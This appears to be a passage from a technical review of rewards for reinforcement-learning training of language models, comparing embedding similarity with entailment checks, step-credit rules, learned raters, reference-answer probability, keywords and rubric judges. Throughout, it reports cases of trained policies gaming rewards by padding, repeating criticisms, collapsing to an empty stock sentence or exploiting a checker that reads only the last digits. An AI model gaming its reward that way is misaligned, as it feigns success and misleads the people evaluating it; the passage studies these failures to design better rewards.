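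If an embedding is the average of fixed token vectors, repeating the whole text would leave the score unchanged. A reward that averages over steps is easier to exploit. Suppose a trace has one step with an alignment of 0.98 and another with 0.60, for a mean of 0.79. Repeating the better step three more times raises the mean to 0.90 without improving the weak step. Text beyond the encoder's input limit doesn't affect the cosine, so similarity gives the policy no reason to keep that text relevant.

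### What happened in training

There seems to be no published training run in which embedding similarity rose while correctness fell. In the Italian exam study, accuracy was at least as high with the cosine reward as with ROUGE-L. Plashchinsky's policy produced almost deterministic rewrites, which could reflect a learned template, but nobody judged their quality. Few studies measured both similarity and correctness, so the lack of documented failures is only weak reassurance.

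Other kinds of reward have produced clear failures. In the case closest to embedding similarity, a language model rather than an encoder compares the trained model's text with a human reference. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to criticise two answers and choose the better one. Part of the reward depends on how well the model's criticisms match a person's criticisms of the same answers.

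Wang and colleagues first measured how well the model's criticisms matched a person's by recall, the share of the person's points that the model also makes. The model learned to produce too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. They then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's, so irrelevant points lowered the reward. They also added a second model to predict the reward where no human criticism was available. In long runs, the model being trained began to repeat identical criticisms. Its answers became far too long, and the similarity part of the reward kept rising while the reward for choosing the better answer fell. In response, Wang and colleagues prompted the language model that calculates the similarity to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for either failure.

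Recall had looked like the best measure before training. On 49 hand-labelled criticisms, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing the texts, recall over all the points gave the right verdict on 46 and F1 on 42. The small difference could be chance, but the result shows that a test on fixed texts reveals little about how a policy will exploit a measure during training. The padding rule above suggests that cosine falls between recall and F1 in how strongly it penalises padding, since unlikely additions lower the score but many doubtful ones do not.

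A checklist reward failed in a similar way. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic text, trained a model to write scientific abstracts with eight specified attributes, such as the research field, the organism and the type of data. One output scored 8 out of 8 because it touched on every attribute, though it was little more than a one-line summary and lacked the detail and style of an abstract. An encoder might also give such a text a fairly high cosine because it names the right subjects, though the missing detail should lower the score somewhat.

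*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) rewards the structure of an argument without using a reference. A classifier labels the role of each sentence, such as claim, evidence or expression of doubt. The reward is higher when sentences have clear roles and follow approved orders, for example when reasoning leads to a claim. When this was the only reward, the reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for length produced text that was well structured but factually irrelevant. Yet across 273 model-benchmark combinations, the structure score correlated with accuracy at 0.74, so it was a good indicator of quality until a policy was trained to raise it.

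### How much of a gain is wording?

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, estimated how much of an increase in reward came from style. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems from AIME 2024, using process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, and no separate reward for correct answers. With one of these reward models, Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%.

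They then had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may come from features that survive rewording, such as the inclusion of more steps, rather than from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The original policy could hardly solve these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. An easier set might have given a less extreme result.

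The same test would be informative for a policy trained on cosine similarity, but researchers would also have to rephrase the original policy's texts and compare the two drops in cosine. Rewording lowers the cosine of almost any text that already resembles the reference, as Zhou and colleagues found with rewritten solutions. A much larger drop for the trained policy would suggest that it had learned the experts' wording more than their arguments.

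With another process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, training instead reduced every answer to "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. This reward model penalizes errors, and an answer with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors. A cosine reward should resist this trick, because the sentence contains nothing specific to the reference.

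*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) found a similar gap between reward and correctness in an artificial task. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that began incorrectly but ended with the correct two digits. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

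The paper also derives when training makes the checker accept more answers while fewer are correct. Assuming the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Training can therefore raise p and still lower correctness if q grows fast enough. In the digit task, q ended at about 98%.

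### What may limit the drift

The three common safeguards are a penalty for moving away from the starting model, shorter training, and a reward for correct answers. The evidence is strongest for rewarding correct answers.

The penalty is usually a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀. For a given reward R, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

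> π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp[R(y)/β]

In the hedging example, the midway text has an expected reward 0.049 higher than a committed one. Training to the optimum would multiply the odds of hedging over committing by exp(0.049/β), which is 1.6 for β = 0.1 and about 130 for β = 0.01. A strong penalty (large β) can therefore keep the shift toward hedging small. GRPO weakens the penalty's effect, though, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward.

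The penalty also holds back improvements, because it applies to better arguments as well as better imitations. Moya and colleagues prove that regularisation cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Suppose that, among the answers the checker accepts, the right ones were wrong and the wrong ones right. The training record would look the same, so a method that relies on it would make the same update. An update that removes errors in the first case would therefore remove correct answers in the second. Regularisation could still help in practice, but in Moya and colleagues' simulations, another form of it, which restrains the gradient, still let accepted errors increase.

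Experiments on reward hacking provide little evidence about the effect of KL penalties. Wang and colleagues include one in their training objective, and their longer runs still ended in repeated criticisms, but they don't compare penalties of different strengths. Kim and Yang set theirs to zero, so their failures don't show whether a penalty would have helped.

Some evidence supports keeping training short. The repeated criticisms appeared only late in training, so stopping earlier would presumably have avoided them. But the policy that stopped doing mathematics had collapsed within 100 steps, while Pappone and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with no apparent loss of accuracy. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and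 at 50% it fell throughout. Stopping early helps only in the middle case, and choosing when to stop requires a measure of correctness that isn't part of the reward.

A correctness reward addresses the problem more directly. When Kim and Yang added one to their rewards for structure and length, it reduced the failures they had seen. The resulting model solved 84.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.9% for a model trained on correctness and length alone. So even if a policy exploits a reward used alone, that reward can be useful alongside a check of the answer.

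Wang and colleagues tested a stricter reward that counted similarity only when the model chose the right answer. Without this condition, similarity to the human criticisms stagnated or fell late in training. The effect on final accuracy was smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports averages of 0.648 with the condition and 0.628 without it, but the seven benchmark scores it lists for training with the condition average 0.634. The condition improved five of the seven scores.

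Checking the final answer doesn't cover the steps before it, just as the digit checker ignored everything but the last pair. The correctness term also cancels under GRPO when every answer in a group is right, so it can't discourage hedged or padded reasoning on questions that the policy already answers reliably. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues overcame the checker's limitation by auditing accepted answers in full and using the results to correct each update. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. An equivalent audit for written reasoning would have to check the intermediate steps.

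## Signals that add to similarity or replace it

Checking every step of a reasoning trace takes a lot of work, so most proposals are less thorough. Some keep the similarity reward and add a check for one kind of error that it misses. Others drop embeddings and use the reference differently.

### Similarity only for right answers

The cheapest addition pays for similarity only when the final answer is correct. With c for correctness, s for the cosine and λ for its weight, as before, the reward changes from c + λs to c(1 + λs). This requires an answer checker but almost no extra computation. Here are the GRPO advantages for the earlier group of four answers about the heated jar:

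| Reward | Correct paraphrase | Wrong near-copy | Correct, by the gas law | Wrong, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + s | 1.01 | −0.55 | 0.91 | −1.37 |
| c + 4s | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.62 | −1.69 |
| c(1 + s) | 1.03 | −1.00 | 0.97 | −1.00 |
| c(1 + 4s) | 1.06 | −1.00 | 0.94 | −1.00 |

Under the condition, a wrong answer earns no reward however closely it copies the reference, even if similarity has a large weight. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, whereas without the condition it would have learned to imitate the reference's wording. The drawback is that partial credit disappears on the hardest questions, where a policy that never succeeds might need it most.

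The condition changes nothing in groups where every answer is right, because c is always 1. The near-copy that says the molecules move "slower" but still concludes that the pressure rises keeps its large positive advantage. Wang and colleagues' benchmark gains from the same condition concerned final verdicts, not the arguments for them.

### Checking for contradictions

An entailment model could catch the word "slower" because it reads both texts together. A developer could pair each generated step with the most similar reference step and reduce the reward when the entailment model gives a high probability of contradiction. But such models were weak on mathematics in Golovneva and colleagues' tests, and one performed near chance on the separately written texts where Frias's other repairs failed.

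A stricter check would require the two texts to imply each other, but this rejects many good answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, a study of how to tell whether several answers to one question agree, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. One pair was "Charles Darwin." and a sentence that also gives the year he published his book. An entailment model gave these pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29 over both directions.

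Hoche and colleagues blame the extra detail, which prevents the short answer from implying the long one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average would have been at least 0.5 if the model had always accepted the inference from the long answer to the short one. The model probably also handles fragments poorly, since it gave an average of 0.27 when one text was a full sentence and the other a bare reference such as "Paris". A check that penalises only contradictions might avoid some of these mistakes, if the model labels such pairs neutral.

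Computing time depends on the number of comparisons. Hoche and colleagues compared 20 answers to each question with one another, which took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with the entailment model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with an encoder. A reward with a single reference takes less time because it needs only one comparison per answer. But comparing every step with every reference step adds more comparisons. For two traces of ten steps, this takes 100 passes through the entailment model or 20 through an encoder.

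### Crediting each reference step once

A policy can raise an average over steps by repeating its best step. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that prevents this. Its method, SCPO, trains agents for multi-step tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. Standard training penalises every step of a failed attempt, including the correct ones. SCPO gives some credit back to steps that resemble those of a successful attempt.

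The reference is the longest successful attempt in the same group, so the method needs no expert. A cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and returns a score, rates each failed step against each reference step from 0 to 1. A failed step earns credit for a reference step only if the score M is above a threshold and the reference step lies beyond all those already credited. The credit is

> max(0, M − λ) / (1 − λ)

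where λ is a fixed base level. SCPO adds a multiple of this credit to the step's own return and leaves the outcome of the whole attempt unchanged.

Applied to written reasoning, the rule would remove the gain from repetition. A trace that contains the first step of the triangle solution three times would earn credit for only one of the three reference steps. The rule would not prevent false steps that look right from earning credit. If the cross-encoder gives "the hypotenuse is 16 cm" a score of 0.96 against the correct version, the false step earns nearly full credit.

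Nor does SCPO's default version ensure that the steps come in the right order. It doesn't process the failed steps chronologically, because the early ones are mostly routine moves that would use up the available reference steps. Credited steps can therefore occur in a different order from the reference. That may be harmless in a household task, but a derivation that uses a result before proving it is circular. To detect this, a developer would need the chronological version, which did slightly worse in Xu and colleagues' tests with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters:

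| Training method | Success on household tasks |
|---|---|
| GiGPO, the method that SCPO extends | 86.7% ± 1.7 |
| SCPO | 93.7% ± 4.1 |
| SCPO, chronological order | 90.4% ± 2.0 |
| SCPO, reference steps can earn credit repeatedly | 90.1% ± 1.6 |

The ranges for the SCPO versions are standard deviations over three runs. On a simulated shopping site, success rose from 65.0% with GiGPO to 74.8% with SCPO. The GiGPO figures come from the GiGPO paper, but Xu and colleagues matched its settings. Allowing repeated credit lowered success by 3.6 points, which is less than the spread between runs of the default version. About half the gain over GiGPO remained. The evidence is therefore stronger for the method as a whole than for its rule against repeated credit.

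Scoring the steps lengthened training by 10.4%. Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement in preliminary experiments on mathematics and code. They suggest that the cross-encoder can't reliably distinguish a correct derivation step from a subtly wrong one, a problem that a better rule for assigning credit can't fix.

### Retraining the encoder to notice changed facts

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to make this kind of distinction for short factual answers. To measure the problem, they took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact in each with a plausible wrong one. For example, it changed the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The encoder sentence-t5-large gave these pairs an average cosine of 0.91 before retraining and 0.45 after.

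They made the training data from a language model's own mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 3,160 questions ten times each, and a larger model compared every answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. For 1,720 questions there were at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of a right answer a, another right answer p and a wrong answer n to the same question, with the question placed in front of all three. The loss is

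> L = max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

so the encoder stops learning from an example once the two right answers are closer to each other than a is to the wrong answer, by a margin of at least 0.2. A wrong answer to the same question usually has the same topic and much of the same wording, so the encoder has to find the fact that differs.

The researchers then used the encoder to estimate when a language model is likely to be wrong. The model answers a question 20 times, and low similarity between the answers is treated as a sign that it may be wrong. The AUROC below measures how well this method separates wrong answers from right ones, averaged over 18 combinations of models and datasets not used in training.

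| Training of the encoder | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.679 |
| Pairs of right answers only | 0.650 |
| Right answers, contrasted with answers to other questions | 0.705 |
| Right answers, contrasted with wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Contrasting answers to different questions gave a third of the full gain, presumably because the topic is usually enough to tell them apart. The choice of encoder mattered little, as all-roberta-large-v1 also reached 0.759 after retraining. Leaving out the question lowered the result to 0.742. These figures understate what a good encoder can do, since a model that makes the same mistake 20 times looks confident no matter how well the encoder compares its answers.

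The fall from 0.91 to 0.45 is less general evidence because the pairs came from a different part of the same question collection and from the same process that produced the training answers. Differences in form also still have a large effect. The retrained encoder gave correct full sentences an average cosine of 0.57 with the bare reference, only 0.12 more than it gave contradictory answers in matching form, so a fixed threshold would have little room between them.

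### From single facts to reasoning traces

The study tests only short answers, and there are reasons to expect a smaller gain on reasoning traces. A short answer usually has one decisive fact, so the encoder can learn to give that fact most of the weight. Hoche and colleagues checked 232 correct answers and found that the token with the longest vector was part of the key fact in 72% of them, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random.

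In the simplified model with token vectors at right angles, changing one fact lowers the cosine much less when the trace contains many facts. If a sentence has 20 tokens, 19 with vectors of length 1 and a decisive one with a vector of length w, replacing the decisive token leaves a cosine of 19/(19 + w²), which is 0.45 when w is about 4.8. In a trace of ten such sentences, replacing one decisive token leaves a cosine of about 0.945, because the other nine facts have the same weight and haven't changed.

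Encoding the steps separately would lower the false step's score back to 0.45, but the average over all ten steps would again be 0.945. Only a score based on the worst step would drop sharply, but it would also drop for a valid solution that skips or replaces a reference step.

Labelling the training data would be harder too. Hoche and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. If a developer grouped whole traces by final answer, the molecular and gas-law explanations of the heated jar would count as equivalent, which is desirable. But the encoder could meet the training goal by using only the word "rises" in the last line and ignoring the reasoning before it, in which case the new score would largely repeat the correctness reward.

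Teaching the encoder about reasoning steps would require reliably labeled examples, each with a valid step, a valid rewording and a false version. Even then, the gains might not carry over to models' own mistakes, as with Golovneva and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder. Retraining on wrong answers to the same question is a promising way to detect a changed fact, but we don't yet know whether it can detect a bad inference.

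### Predicting quality ratings

A developer can train a small model to predict how good an answer is, instead of repairing the embedding. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, the 150-million-parameter PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. PrefBERT reads the reference and the generated answer as one input, so it can compare individual words. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, which the paper describes as human ratings. The reward is PrefBERT's predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

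One of their examples asks for a 66-word appeal to save *The Exorcist*, a cancelled television series. A person gave 1 out of 5 to a long reply arguing that a work of fiction cannot be "saved", and 4 to a short, enthusiastic appeal. BERTScore rated the long reply slightly higher than the short one (0.82 versus 0.80), while PrefBERT rated it much lower (0.45 versus 0.82).

They then trained a three-billion-parameter policy with GRPO under different rewards. GPT-4 and four of the researchers rated the answers. The human raters did not see the models' names. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 4 out of 5.

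| Reward | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Larger reward model, no reference | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

PrefBERT clearly improved the answers by both measures. One of the human figures must be wrong, though, because PrefBERT's overall share is 51.0%, while its share on each of the three datasets is between 55% and 60%. A higher overall figure would not change the ranking.

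Li and colleagues chose everyday explanations and instructions as tasks to test qualities such as coherence and conciseness rather than correctness. The trained policy followed length limits better and wrote more fluently. It also used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%, which may have made them easier to read or may only have raised their scores. These results don't show that PrefBERT would give a lower score to a fluent explanation with one false step. A developer could test this with pairs of valid and altered traces, as with an encoder.

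### The probability of the reference answer

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid comparing reasoning texts at all. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The method then removes that answer, puts the reference answer in its place, and reads off the probability that the policy itself gives to each token of it. Reasoning that leads towards the right answer should make those tokens more likely. The reward is

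> R = clip(r − r₀, 0, 1)

where r is the average probability of the reference answer's tokens after the reasoning, and r₀ is the same average without any reasoning. Clipping replaces negative values with 0. The subtraction removes credit for answers that the policy could have guessed from the question.

This method scores both the molecular and gas-law explanations well, whatever their wording, because both make "rises" likely. No comparison with a reference trace can do this. The method also removes the incentive to hedge. If the policy assigns equal probability to "rises" and "falls" before it reasons, r₀ is 0.5. Reasoning that then makes one answer certain scores 0.5 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, an average of 0.25. Reasoning that leaves both equally likely scores 0.

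Invalid steps still go undetected if they lead to the right answer. The triangle trace that switches from a hypotenuse of 16 cm to the correct 13 cm makes "30" very likely, so it gets a high reward.

Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them makes the reward less sensitive to one unusual word. In Yu and colleagues' example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the average from 0.54 to 0.55, but it increases the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, from 0.18 to 0.32. Training with the product instead of the average lowered the policy's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, from 55.4 to 33.5.

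But averaging also dilutes a decisive word, as it does in an encoder. Suppose a reference answer has seven tokens, six of them routine words with a probability of 0.9 each. If the seventh is "rises", the average is 0.91 when the policy gives that word a probability of 0.98 and 0.77 when the policy gives it 0.02. A drop of 0.16 in the probability of each routine word would cancel the difference. The method therefore suits short reference answers best.

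Yu and colleagues had people label eight answers to each of 100 questions and measured how well different rewards separated right from wrong. On general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUROC of only 0.61 and a model trained as a checker had 0.69. The probability reward did better than both, even with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. On mathematics, the rule-based checker already reached 0.95. The training results below are averages over seven benchmarks, and the two rewards used the same questions from outside mathematics:

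| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

The gain over rules is substantial for Llama and about one point or less for the other two. The method needs no second model, but it adds one pass of the policy over each answer and one per question to compute r₀. It measures how the reasoning affects the answer, so it is closer to a graded correctness reward than to a judgement of the reasoning.

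### Keywords, actions and facts taken from the reference

Other methods extract the parts of a reference answer that a program can check. Jiang and colleagues have a language model list the reference's key points and pick a few keywords for each. The keywords together make up about 15% of the text. For each key point, the reward function finds the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts and divides its length by the larger of the two keyword counts, then averages these scores over the key points. With three references, it keeps the best match for each point. A second part of the reward runs small programs that check the answer's length, formatting and similar properties.

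Keyword matching gives a single decisive word more weight than embedding similarity does. If the jar reference had one key point with the keywords "molecules", "faster", "harder" and "rises", the copy ending in "falls" would score 0.75, while its embedding similarity might be 0.97. But the valid paraphrase, which uses none of these four words, would score 0, and a sentence saying that the molecules do not move faster would still match "faster". Extra references help with paraphrases if one of them uses the answer's vocabulary, but they don't help with negation.

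*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits an expert's solution into a series of actions and rewards the policy at each step for producing an action similar to the expert's. The policy can reason in its own words before each action, and the reward doesn't score that reasoning. The policy gets a useful signal even when all its final answers would be wrong. The paper reports the best results from training with this reward first and then with a correctness reward. A valid solution that uses another method would presumably still score badly, because its next action differs from the expert's.

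A knowledge graph offers a reference that isn't a text. It stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them, for example a tumour, "causes" and a symptom. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* builds each medical question from a path of such triples and rewards a trace for mentioning the entities on that path:

> R = min(1.2 × coverage + b, 1.5)

Coverage is the share of words in the path's entities that appear in the trace. The bonus b is 0.3 if at least two of those words appear and 0 otherwise. A repetition penalty can lower the result. A right answer adds 0.1 to the reward, and a wrong one subtracts 1.

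The paper also tried rewarding word overlap with an expert trace, measured by the Jaccard index, and found this "sub-optimal" compared with the coverage reward. It suggests that the policy learned to imitate the style of the expert's text instead of combining facts. The Jaccard index penalises every word that isn't in the expert's trace, while the coverage reward lets the policy explain the facts in different words.

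But the new reward still counts words, though from a shorter and better list. It checks the entities but not the relations between them, so "the drug causes the disease" scores the same as "the drug treats the disease". The weights can also favour the wrong trace. A wrong answer that mentions every entity on the path gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a right answer that reaches its conclusion through other facts may get only 0.1. A wrong answer scores higher than that right answer once its coverage exceeds two thirds.

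### Rubrics and the judges that grade them

A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, and an LLM judge decides whether each item is met. For the jar question, the items might be that the volume stays fixed, that heating makes the molecules move faster, and that the pressure rises. The reward is the share of items the judge accepts, sometimes weighted. Unlike a keyword search, a judge can recognise a paraphrase and reject a negation. An item can also require something no similarity score can express, such as "every step follows from the ones before it". A rubric that lists only the expert's steps would still penalise the gas-law answer, so its items have to allow other methods.

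An LLM judge requires at least one call to a large model for every answer, and the policy can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the reader. For example, the checklist reward for scientific abstracts gave a one-line summary 8 out of 8. Judges can also favor long answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 graded answers by written criteria that included conciseness, but among the trained models it gave the highest marks to one that wrote 710 words on average. People rated that model below the untrained one. A policy trained on GPT-4's grades could have learned to write long answers too. In Pappone and colleagues' exam study, training with an LLM judge led to the same accuracy as training with the cosine reward, but the explanations were rated lower.

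Jiang and colleagues tested several of these rewards under the same conditions, training with GRPO on 10,000 open-ended instructions. The first two columns of results show average scores on five instruction-following tests, for policies with three and seven billion parameters. The last column shows the smaller policy's score on the MATH competition problems.

| Reward | Instructions, 3B | Instructions, 7B | MATH, 3B |
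|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 54.0 |
| Random numbers | 11.0 | 12.6 | 59.7 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 23.8 | 31.6 | 59.9 |
| Probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 | 58.7 |
| Rubric graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 | 58.2 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 28.8 | 37.3 | 59.6 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 60.6 |

Keywords and style checks did best, and they lengthened training by only 0.71% compared with random rewards. Word overlap did much worse than the other informative rewards. The probability reward was at a disadvantage because the references here are long responses rather than short answers. The rubric reward relied on a fairly small judge and might do better with a stronger one.

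In the mathematics column, random rewards raised the score on MATH by 5.7 points, and only the keyword reward beat them by more than a few tenths of a point. An improvement on a reasoning benchmark therefore doesn't show that the reward taught the policy anything about reasoning. The comparison also has no reward based on sentence embeddings, so we can't use it to estimate how much a developer would gain by switching from cosine similarity to any of these rewards.

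### Needs, strengths and failures

| Signal | What it needs | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only for right answers | An answer checker | Wrong final answers | Ignores false steps behind a right answer; teaches nothing when every answer is wrong |
| Entailment check | A pass of an entailment model for each pair of texts | Plain contradictions and negations | Can reject valid rewordings; weak on mathematics |
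| Each reference step credited once | A cross-encoder and a successful attempt | Repetition and partial progress | Credits false steps that resemble true ones; default version ignores order |
| Encoder retrained on wrong answers | Right and wrong answers to the same questions | A changed fact in a short answer | One error among many facts may barely register; untested on traces |
| Predicted quality rating | A reference and thousands of rated answers | Poor style and ignored instructions | Not trained to check reasoning steps |
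| Probability of the reference answer | A short reference answer | Reasoning that leads away from the right answer | Accepts invalid steps that reach it |
| Keywords and style checks | A language model to extract them from references | Missing terms and wrong format | Misses negation; penalises synonyms |
| Similarity to expert actions | Expert solutions divided into steps | Departures from the expert's next step | Likely to penalise other valid methods |
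| Knowledge-graph path | A graph and a path for each question | Missing entities | Ignores the relations between them; can favour a wrong answer |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | Written criteria and a large model | In principle, any error the criteria cover | Policy can learn to write long or superficially complete answers |
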